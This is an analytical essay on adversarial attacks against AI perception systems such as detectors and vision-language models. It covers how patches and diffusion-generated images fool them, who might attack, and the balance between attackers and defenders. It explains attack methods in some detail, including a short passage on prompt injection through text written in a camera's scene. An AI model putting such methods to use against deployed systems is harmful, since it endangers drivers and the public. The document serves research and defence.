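# Dual-use risks of automated adversarial attacks on AI perception systems

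## How perception systems are attacked and what automation changes

A perception system is software that uses sensor data, here mostly camera images, to identify what is present, such as a stop sign ahead, a pedestrian on the left or a particular employee's face at the door. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and identity checks rely on such software. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make the system err where a person would not. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to compute these inputs in 2013. For years afterwards, making an attack that worked outside the laboratory required a specialist.

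Some of the work of attacking a perception system no longer requires an expert. Image generators (models that produce pictures from a text description) can replace the calculation of the pattern that fools the system, and agents built on language models can carry out several stages of an attack in sequence. The same software can help an engineer find the weak points of a car's camera system or help an attacker exploit them. How much expertise automation replaces, and for whom, depends on what an attack involves, so this section explains the mechanics first.

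### From image to label

The simplest perception model is a classifier, which takes an image and returns one label for all of it. The software reads the image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The classifier computes a score for every possible label and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. For a close-up of a road sign, the output might be 0.96 for "stop", 0.03 for "yield" and the remaining 0.01 split among the other labels.

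A car's camera usually captures a street with dozens of things in it, so the software has to find a sign before it can identify it. An object detector does both. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector's output as a list of detections, each with four coordinates for a box and a probability for every class. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, while a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies each region. Both types then drop every detection whose confidence falls below a set threshold, which was 50% by default in the detection software that Chen and colleagues used.

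*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2018) explains that a detector loses an object when either the confidence in its box or the probability of its class falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the detector discards a pedestrian scored at 49% just as it does one scored at 1%, and the rest of the car receives neither detection. Hiding attacks lower these scores so that the system misses an object that is there, while appearing attacks raise them so that it reports an object that is not. An attack that makes the system label a stop sign as a person does both. Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. Faster R-CNN, for example, may place many overlapping boxes of different sizes over one sign, and the attack has to succeed in all of them.

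### The arithmetic of small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an account of the weakness that needs little more than multiplication and addition. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σwᵢxᵢ, and an attacker who may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score, the attacker's best choice is to move every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. (To lower it, he does the reverse.) Every term then pushes the same way, and the score shifts by

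ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and ε is also 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image), the score falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, an image that started at +5 (99.3% confidence) ends at −10 (less than 0.01%).

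A random pattern of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and its typical size is ε·√(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.04 if every weight has size 0.01. The designed pattern's effect is nearly 400 times as large. This is why a model can work on ordinary photographs with grain and compression but still fail when someone adds a faint, calculated pattern.

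Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method therefore treats the network as linear near a given image. It computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each input, and uses its sign to shift each pixel in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, the method drove one network to an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which people can see but which doesn't stop them from reading the digits easily. In a demonstration on a photograph, a change of 0.007 was enough to cause an error. Later methods, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps instead of one large one.

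### Patches, and what the attacker knows

An attacker who can edit an image file can make faint changes across the whole image. An attacker in front of a camera can't edit the file, so they use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes an error when the camera sees it. *DetectorGuard* (2021) formally defines a patch attack as one in which the attacker can set the pixels inside one limited region to any value but can't change the rest. The region must be small enough that a person can still recognise the object. The patch may be on the object, next to it or far away from it. Distant patches can work because some detectors also use pixels outside a box when they label what is in it.

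Attackers normally compute both the faint pattern and the patch from gradients, which requires access to the model. White-box attackers know the target's internals, black-box attackers see only its outputs or nothing at all, and NIST groups the cases in between as grey-box. An attacker who can submit images to a black-box system can vary them and use the changes in its confidence, or in the final label alone, to estimate how to alter the image further. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They suit a cloud service better than a car, whose camera software does not accept queries from outsiders.

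The alternative is to use a surrogate, a model that the attacker can examine, in place of the target. The attacker computes the pattern on the surrogate and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't computed for. Much of the argument about who could mount an attack depends on how often patterns transfer, and the figures vary widely.

Chen and colleagues computed three stop-sign patterns on one version of Faster R-CNN and ran photographs of the printed signs through seven other detectors. Six of the seven still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the pattern designed to cause any error. The pattern designed to produce the label "person" was more effective, and two of the seven detectors missed the stop sign in 13 and 14 of the 15 photographs. At about the same time, Zhao and colleagues reported transfer rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors. More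 recently, *VFACamou* (2026) reported that a camouflage texture computed on Faster R-CNN scored between 40 and 96 out of 100 against eight detectors, while AdvYolo, an older method in the same comparison, scored between 0.1 and 48. Transfer seems to be improving, but all of these targets are published research detectors, which are probably more similar to the detectors used to compute the attacks than a manufacturer's private model would be.

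### From file to print

In 2017 it was unclear whether a printed attack on a detector could work at all. Another group had misled classifiers by covering stop signs with posters and stickers. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's pictures and videos, and both detectors found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. They explained that the earlier experiment had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to place its own box and never does so exactly, so the pattern reaches the classifying stage with a different shift, size and tilt in every frame. The light also changes, and neither the printer nor the camera reproduces the pattern's colours exactly.

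ShapeShifter answered the doubt within a year. Chen and colleagues used a technique called Expectation over Transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average over many distorted views. In simplified form, the attacker searches for the pattern p that minimises

average over x and t of L(F(x + t(p)), y′) + c·‖p − p₀‖²

Here x is a background picture, t is a random shift, rotation or change of size, and x + t(p) is the background with the distorted sign laid over it. F is the detector, and L measures how far its output is from the label y′ the attacker wants. The last term keeps the distorted sign close to an ordinary sign p₀, and c sets how closely.

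The detector labelled the printed sign a person in 13 of 15 indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away. With a fainter version of the same pattern, it did so in only 2, so making the attack less noticeable also made it less reliable. Even the strong pattern failed at an angle of 60 degrees. In video taken from a car moving across a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, the detector labelled the sign a person in 190 of 405 frames and a stop sign in one, and detected nothing there in the other 214.

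Later measurements confirm that distance and light matter. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of printed patch. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres, and stronger light also weakened the attacks. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) were most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. Zhao and colleagues reported attacks that worked at distances from 1 to 25 metres, with success rates of up to 92.4%, but they had white-box access to the detector.

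These numbers are hard to compare because one group counts photographs, another counts video frames, and a third counts repeated trials at a fixed spot. A rate per frame also does not translate directly into a rate of missed stops, since a car's camera takes many frames before the car has to brake.

### Text in the picture

Vision-language models take images and text as input and respond with text or actions. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues adapted several of these models to driving tasks and tested them against shadows on traffic signs, a doctored road surface and camouflage on vehicles. The attacks reduced the accuracy of conventional networks by 33% to 74%, and that of the vision-language models by less than 8% on average. This is encouraging, but all three attacks come from earlier work on conventional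 driving software, and an attack designed for vision-language models would be a harder test.

Because these models can read, they can also be attacked through text in the scene, unlike a plain detector. MohajerAnsari and colleagues count the ability to understand the words on a sign among the models' advantages. But a model's answer depends on both the text in the scene and the operator's instructions, and nothing reliably marks which is which. A false caption can bias the model's description of an object towards the caption, and a written command can affect the model as though the operator had typed it. NIST lists the general problem, instructions that reach a model through outside material, as indirect prompt injection. This kind of attack needs no gradient. The attacker writes a sentence, and any skill required is in the wording, which language models do well.

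### The six steps of an attack

A printed attack on a camera system in the street takes six steps. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, has entries similar to most of them, including creating a "proxy" model and verifying the attack. The ShapeShifter experiment illustrates what the steps required when people did them by hand.

1. Choose the goal. The attacker decides which error to cause, in which system and under what conditions. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" as false labels because these are fairly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. For some other labels the pattern might have had to depart so far from a stop sign that people would no longer take it for one. Knowing which errors are within reach takes experience with the type of model.
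2. Get a model to work against. Chen and colleagues downloaded a public one. Against a private system the attacker has to obtain a copy, query the system or train an imitation, and the last of these takes data and a working knowledge of machine learning.
3. Compute the pattern. This was the specialist's step. Faster R-CNN prunes its proposed regions by an operation that lets no gradient through, and the team had to devise a way round it. They then set the strength of the pattern by hand for each target.
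4. Make it physical. The work is closer to a print shop's than to a laboratory's. A single sign could take more than half an hour to print.
5. Place it. Somebody has to go to the spot and put the object up, where others may notice. The researchers used a parking lot so that their signs would not disrupt other vehicles.
6. Check that it works. The team filmed from a moving car with a real stop sign beside the false one, then ran the detector over every frame. An attacker without the target model can check only against a surrogate, or by trying the real system and watching what it does.

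Automating one step of an attack does not remove the others, so anyone who claims that automation has made attacks easy should say which steps it has automated.

### What software had taken over by 2020

The first stage of automation, packaging known attacks into software libraries, has already happened. CleverHans was an early attack library. In the version described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the fast gradient sign method is a single function call with one main setting. Foolbox packaged various gradient-based and noise-based attacks together. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), gave attacks and defences a common interface to the popular machine-learning frameworks. IBM transferred the toolbox to LF AI, a Linux Foundation project, in July 2020. Its site now lists 39 attack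 modules and 29 defence modules, and the tasks they support include object detection. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used IBM's toolbox unmodified and Foolbox with only slight changes.

Attacks still had to be tuned. An attack with badly chosen settings fails and makes a weak defence look strong, which had been a recurring problem in the field. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and takes the defence's worst result on each image, so the user has nothing to tune.

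By about 2020, an attacker with a copy of a classifier could mislead it with image files without understanding the calculation involved. Computing the pattern and testing it on a screen had once been a research project, but now each took a few lines of code. Attackers could use a public model if one was suitable, but they still had to know how to program.

The libraries helped much less with printed attacks on detectors. Chen and colleagues published their code, but adapting it to a different detector or object took much the same knowledge as before. Printing and placing the attack remained manual work, and the libraries could not supply a good surrogate for a private system.

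### Dual use

A tool is dual-use when it serves both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. Attack software is a clear case because the same generator can test a perception system or attack it, and nothing in the program separates the two uses. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, names CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as research libraries that "can be weaponized by an adversary". LF AI describes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, equally accurately, as a way to evaluate, defend and verify models.

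Attack tools have measurable value to defenders, so weakening the tools would also harm defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues added their own adversarial images to a network's training, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%. Zheng and colleagues generated 94 kinds of patch, applied them to produce 94,000 images, and used those images to improve existing defences by about 15%. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against a worst-case adversary, and notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

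Testing and attacking differ in the steps before and after the pattern is calculated. A manufacturer's own tester has authorized access to the model and can stop once the pattern has worked on a screen or a closed track. An attacker usually lacks the model and has to put the object where strangers will encounter it. Faster computation helps both, but better transfer to unknown models helps the attacker more, because the manufacturer's tester doesn't need a surrogate model. Independent researchers who examine a product without its maker's cooperation, however, have no more access to the model than an attacker does and want the same tools.

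## Who could attack, with what access and to what end

A threat model describes what a possible attacker wants, what they know about the target and what they can do to it. Security researchers can use one to identify which attackers gain most when software computes the adversarial pattern, but not to estimate how many such attackers there are.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which contains NIST's taxonomy, sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. Availability attacks keep other people from using the system when they need it, integrity attacks make it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Doctored signs and clothing are integrity attacks of the type NIST calls evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model.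 Privacy attacks matter here mainly as preparation, because one of them, model extraction, can give an attacker a surrogate for the target model.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Five are control of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to submit queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can tamper with training examples but can't choose their labels. An attacker with a printed sign controls only part of the input, because they can't set the distance, the light or the camera. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that the model learns in training and responds to later. This kind of attack usually requires control of both the training data and the input.

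NIST classifies an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers usually apply these terms to the model alone, while an attacker faces a whole system. For example, an attacker could have a perfect copy of a car's detector without knowing how the car crops and filters its images. Apruzzese and colleagues prefer to classify systems by what outsiders can see. Some systems, such as the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, have public source code that anyone can study. Others are closed but still return an answer to their users. Apruzzese and colleagues call a third group invisible because the people being judged may not learn whether, when or why anything happened. A street camera is invisible in this sense to nearly everyone who walks past it.

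### The vandal and the person avoiding cameras

A vandal wants to make any passing car do something wrong. Automation could take over most of the first three of the six steps in a printed attack. An agent can suggest an error to aim for, download a public detector as the surrogate and compute the pattern, and an image generator may make the surrogate unnecessary. The vandal still has to print the object, carry it to a junction and put it up in public view. Checking whether the attack worked is harder still. If a car drives past as normal, its software may have resisted the pattern, the pattern may have been too far away, or a human may have been driving, and the vandal usually can't tell which. If the attack works, the harm ranges from a needless stop to a collision, and it falls on strangers for as long as the object stays up.

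A person avoiding surveillance wants a camera to miss them or fail to match their face. This attacker may be a burglar, but may also be a protester or somebody hiding from a violent former partner. They can easily place the adversarial pattern because they wear it, and they need no design skill if somebody else sells the garment. But they lack feedback, and may not find out that the system has recognised them until the police arrive, if at all.

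Wearing a printed pattern to evade face recognition is hard because a camera takes so many pictures. One that films someone for a minute at 25 frames per second takes 1,500. A pattern that hides the wearer in 95% of them fails in the other 75, and a single clear picture of the face may be enough for a match. People may also notice the pattern. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that stops a face-recognition model from identifying the wearer. They point out that any human observer who sees an obvious sticker can tell that the wearer is trying to hide. Most wearers do little harm, but the harm is serious when the wearer is the person the watchlist was set up to find.

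### The fraudster and the state

Automation helps a fraudster who wants to pass a remote identity check more than it helps the vandal or the wearer. The fraudster submits a picture or video from home, so he may not need to print anything or travel. He also learns whether each attempt was accepted or rejected, feedback that the vandal and the wearer lack, and a program can use it to try again. The rest of the scheme is mostly ordinary crime, such as obtaining other people's documents and collecting the money without leaving a trail. The harm is financial, and it can recur as often as the method works.

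In a competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages (imitations of real sites that collect passwords) so that seven detectors failed to flag them. They saw each detector's score after every query. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals were doing. One contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, apparently by automation and with little human effort. Automation can therefore make up for a lack of skill if the target allows thousands of queries.

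Many services don't give attackers direct access to a model or clear feedback from it. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before any model judges the content, and a blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. A bank that limits attempts and doesn't reveal why it rejects them removes much of the advantage a fraudster gets from automation.

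States and well-funded criminal groups can already hire specialists, so automation mainly saves them time. They can also get access that other attackers can't, by buying the product and taking it apart, stealing the model, bribing an employee, or tampering with a supplier's training data, which could let them plant backdoors. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against paying for attack-resistant models, but make an exception for governments because governments' adversaries can pursue many methods of attack at once. A state might hide vehicles from aerial reconnaissance, or disrupt traffic in several places on a chosen day, though disrupting traffic would still require people on the ground, who could be caught. A criminal group could also sell finished patterns, which its customers could use without any skill.

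### The cheapest route

Many of these attackers have an easier way to get what they want. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticizing research that was justified by scenarios involving doctored stop signs. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. Knocking the sign down also defeats the detector every time, from any angle and in any light, while a subtle pattern may not transfer to the car's model at all. Signs do blow over or go missing, so the designers of a self-driving car have to deal with their absence anyway.

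Gilmer and colleagues' other examples involve people as well as machines. A driver could print a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, but the misreading may only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with a spray or cover that makes the plate unreadable to both. Someone who wants to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses, because the mask also fools the guard. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could only sensibly attack with a change no human could see, and found none.

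Attackers who set out to fool the model may not need a calculated pattern. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defended model for handwritten digits by drawing a line at a random angle across each image. The digit stayed readable, and half the time the attack needed six tries or fewer to cause an error.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues access to the records of its working phishing detector, which compares images of logos and page layouts. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial. The most common tricks were restyling the company name, blurring the logo and cropping, all of which anyone can do in an image editor.

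This supports Gilmer's argument, but less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The sample included only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any computed attack that left the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can prove from an image how its maker produced it. They end their slides for a 2023 conference talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Vassilev and colleagues omit this caveat when they summarise the study for NIST. In the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) endorses the view that real attackers do not compute gradients, and describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

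### When the pattern costs almost nothing

A tailored adversarial pattern has three disadvantages compared with a bag over a stop sign: it takes expertise to make, it may not work on models other than the one it was designed against, and it fails at some distances and angles. Automation removes the first, but the other two remain unless the tools also produce better patterns. A vandal who only wants a car to miss the sign has no reason to prefer the pattern even if it is free, because both methods require someone to go to the junction and the bag already works.

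Covering a road sign with a bag is less useful to an attacker who needs to go unnoticed. Human drivers will see the bag and one of them will report it, while an adversarial pattern that leaves the sign readable might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and is easier to deny, though they don't regard stealth as a strict requirement for any attacker. When a pattern took a specialist months to make, few people would have made one to gain a few extra weeks, but some will if it takes an afternoon. The same applies to an attacker who wants to affect one make of car and leave other traffic alone, which a bag cannot do.

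Crude methods are often enough for appearing attacks. Shops sell T-shirts printed with speed-limit signs. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which real cars stopped for a flat "phantom" of a human figure. The figure did look like a person, so the attack needed no optimisation.

The most expensive part of an attack also differs between crimes. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that for criminals the optimisation "is not the expensive part". He thinks the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable signature. This is software engineering, which language-model agents now do well. If Berlin is right, automation could matter more to online fraud, which was limited by engineering, than to attacks on road signs, which are limited by transfer and the need to travel to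 the junction.

Raff and colleagues add that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security but does nothing to protect its models, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest one left. The argument that attackers choose the easiest route is therefore sound in principle, but the conclusion that adversarial patterns are too much trouble depends on how much effort they took before 2023.

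### A hypothetical count

A small model helps to keep the separate effects apart. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that each able person makes one attempt:

successful attacks = people willing × share of them able × success rate per attempt

Suppose 10,000 people want to fool a particular kind of camera system, 0.1% of them have the skill to try, and 5% of attempts succeed (close to the 6.67% rate in one set of tests on commercial vehicles). Ten people would try, with an expected 0.5 successes. If software raised the share who can try to 20%, 2,000 people would try, with an expected 100 successes.

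| Hypothetical case | Willing | Share able | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Software computes the pattern | 10,000 | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| The same, but the patterns transfer badly | 10,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 10 |
| The same as the second case, but 95% choose a cruder method | 500 | 20% | 5% | 5 |

Automation mainly increases the share of people able to attack. It doesn't change the success rate unless the tools also make patterns that transfer better, or the target gives feedback that a program can use. As the third row shows, a worse pattern available to more people can do more damage than a good one available to a few. A defender would have to cut the success rate from 5% to 0.025% to bring the second case back down to 0.5.

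The number of people willing to attack is the least certain figure, and it is the one affected by the argument that attackers take the easiest route. Anyone content to put a bag over a sign doesn't need an adversarial attack and drops out of the count. But willingness also depends on the effort required. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that attackers weigh effort and expense against benefit. On that assumption, some people who would never have spent months on a prank will spend an evening on one if automation reduces the work to that.

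In the model, the share of states able to attack is already close to 100%, so automation can hardly raise it. Any increase in the threat from states has to come from more attempts or better ones. The 200-fold increase in the example comes entirely from people who had the motive but lacked the skill.

The model also counts only one attempt per person. Someone who makes 14 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Software can produce 14 designs as easily as one, but a vandal would still have to travel to a junction for each attempt, while a fraudster at a computer could repeat attempts much more easily. The attempts are also not independent if all the designs come from the same surrogate and fail for the same reason.

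### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Developers are arguably the main beneficiaries of automated attacks. Because they have the model, they can run the same generator an attacker would use against it thousands of times before the product goes on sale, then train the model on the inputs that fool it.

Gilmer and colleagues give a less obvious reason, which is that it matters who moves first. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces inputs of a particular kind, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. This applies to an attacker who gets a pattern from a public image generator without access to the target, because the developer can use the same generator. The defender loses this advantage once the attacker adapts each pattern to the finished model, because there is then no fixed supply of examples to train on. By this reasoning, developers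 can best prepare for the automated attacks that are easiest to carry out.

Studies of computer security suggest that defenders could have a similar advantage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they keep up with new weaknesses and tactics, but says this is far from guaranteed. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), which side gains more will vary from tool to tool, and decisions about research and deployment can shift the outcome.

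*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both attackers and defenders. Defenders choose the terrain and can make attackers get through every layer, while attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success. That last advantage comes from computer networks, where a single break-in can open everything behind it, and it applies only partly to cameras. A car that misses one stop sign doesn't give the attacker control of other cars. But cars of the same model may run the same software, so a pattern that works on one may well work on the others until the manufacturer changes the software.

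That change can take a long time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that optimism about AI-aided defence is justified for a few well-equipped companies, while most rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to deploy fixes quickly. The paper is about corporate networks, but a car park with ten-year-old cameras is in much the same position. Its deployer bought the system, has no access to the model and may not know that an update exists. A manufacturer that can update its cars remotely is better placed, but it still has to retrain the model and check that the new version isn't worse at detecting pedestrians.

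That check matters because hardening a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Raff and colleagues work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy that hardening costs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all errors are equally costly, and training costs nothing extra, hardening pays only when

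z < A · p

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the hardened model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one road sign in a million is an attack, that limit falls to about 0.0001 percentage points, and it is still only about 0.1 if an error caused by an attack is a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one. A manufacturer could therefore find a real weakness by testing with the attacker's own tools and still have good reason not to fix it until attacks become more common.

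## Experiments with image generators

The generators in these experiments are nearly all diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, while a text prompt steers each step. Researchers have turned such models against detectors in two ways. In the first, the detector's errors also steer the generator, and setting this up takes much the same knowledge as computing a patch directly. In the second, the user only types a prompt. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers, makes a similar distinction between attacks that exploit the generator's gradients and attacks that only use it to render a picture.

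### Steering the generator with a detector

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, set out to make clothing patches that hide the wearer from a person detector and still look like ordinary pictures. They begin with a generated image, such as a dog. A program pastes it onto the people in training photographs, runs the detector and records its confidence in the most clearly detected person in each photograph. The program then passes the gradient of that confidence back through the generator to find changes to the image that lower the confidence. In every round, it also adds noise to the image and has the generator remove it under the same prompt, which keeps the dog recognisable as the patch becomes more effective.

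The team scored the results by average precision, with each detector's performance on unpatched photographs set to 100. Averaged over nine detectors, a patch of random noise lowered the score to 73, an unsteered generated picture to 66, and a patch steered using all nine detectors to 32. Prompting alone therefore lowered the score 7 points more than noise did when used to hide a person, and the specialist's steering lowered it another 34. Printed on T-shirts and filmed from about two metres, the steered patches lowered the score to about 23, but only against a small detector to which the team had full access.

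*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) starts from any picture the attacker chooses. It works out the partly noisy version from which the generator would have produced that picture, then uses the detector's gradient to adjust the noisy version, with a limit on how much the picture can change. On 288 test photographs, the original picture misled YOLOv3 at a rate of 30% and the finished patch at 70%. Against Faster R-CNN, the rate rose only from 23% to 39%. A plain grey patch reached about 17% on both detectors, presumably because it covers part of the person. Optimising the patches a second time made them stronger but less like the original picture.

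Wang and colleagues then printed nine designs on T-shirts, photographed 20 volunteers in places such as a subway station and a shopping mall, and labelled 1,131 pictures so that others could test defences on them.

### Text alone

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested an appearing attack that required no specialist calculation. They asked image generators for a stop sign and, in the same prompt, for changes to the features people use to recognize one. They made the images without computing gradients or using a detector, and called the result the natural denoising diffusion attack.

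Each prompt kept or changed each of four features (shape, colour, text and pattern), which gives 16 combinations. The team generated 50 images per combination with each of three generators, then ran five detectors on the images at a confidence threshold of 50%. An image counted as detected if the detector found at least one stop sign in it. The table gives the average over the five detectors.

| Feature changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
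|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The high figures in the middle rows are understandable, because a red octagon with another word on it still has most of the features of a stop sign. All five detectors were also trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. The stop sign is the only road sign among the 80, so the detectors had no better label for a sign-like plate.

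The bottom row is better evidence of something odd, because those images should contain little that a person would call a stop sign. Detection rates in that row are much lower and depend heavily on the detector. YOLOv3 found a stop sign in 60% of DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images, and YOLOv5 found none. The rates also depend on the object. In a supplement, Sato and colleagues report that the detectors found a fire hydrant in 47% of DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images, compared with only 3% or 4% of those from the other two generators. For horses, Stable Diffusion 2 had the highest rate, at 53%.

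### What people saw

An altered sign counts as an attack only if people don't mistake it for a real one. Sato and colleagues asked 82 people online whether each picture contained a given object. For DeepFloyd IF's stop signs with altered text, 7% of the answers were yes. Since detectors had found a stop sign in 88% of such images, the team concluded that this generator easily makes attacks that 93% of people do not see as stop signs.

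I would not multiply those two numbers, and neither did the team.

The 88% covers all 50 images, while people saw three images per prompt, picked from those that had fooled at least one detector. The baseline was also low, at 65% yes answers for photographs of real stop signs, so people were strict, careless or unsure what the question meant.

The wording may be part of the reason. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the question and quotes it as asking whether there is a "real" sign in the image. A person who sees a red octagon with a nonsense word on it can answer no and still find it very noticeable. Ma and colleagues put the question to 121 people, and 26% saw a real stop sign in text-only images that lacked the word "STOP". Only 18% thought such an image was likely to appear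 in daily life. Most people therefore don't see a real stop sign, but most also think the image looks out of place, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants it to stay up for weeks.

### The Tesla test

Sato and colleagues printed 11 of their images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windshield cameras of a Tesla Model 3. For 8 of the 11, a stop sign appeared on the driver's display. Tesla's software is private, and the team had not tailored the images to it. Some of the prints that the car displayed as stop signs were blue, green or pink, so a chance likeness to a stop sign is a poor explanation.

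The 73% success rate comes from 11 images that the team chose for the high confidence public detectors gave them, especially YOLOv5, the hardest of the five to fool. Eight successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 94% for images chosen this way. DeepFloyd IF, which had done best in the laboratory, supplied one print, and the car did not respond to it. Two of the accepted prints came from Google Duet, which had not been asked to change anything and had drawn the stop signs badly.

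The test also measured what the car displayed, not whether it would brake. Sato and colleagues found the prints less reliable at other distances and wrote that the weakness may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. They told Tesla about the weakness before publishing.

### Why detectors accept the images

Sato and colleagues take their proposed explanation from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). A network learns whatever helps it predict the label, including fine details that people can't make out and that a small change can destroy. Ilyas and colleagues called these details non-robust features. To show that they carry real information about the labels, the team altered pictures slightly until a network gave them a wrong label, then trained new networks on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The labels looked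 wrong to people, but the new networks still worked on ordinary pictures, so they must have learned that information from the alterations.

This would also explain transfer. If the features are in the data, networks trained separately will pick up similar ones, and a picture that exploits them in one network will mislead another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on pictures altered to fool a single model. The types that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the model's adversarial images.

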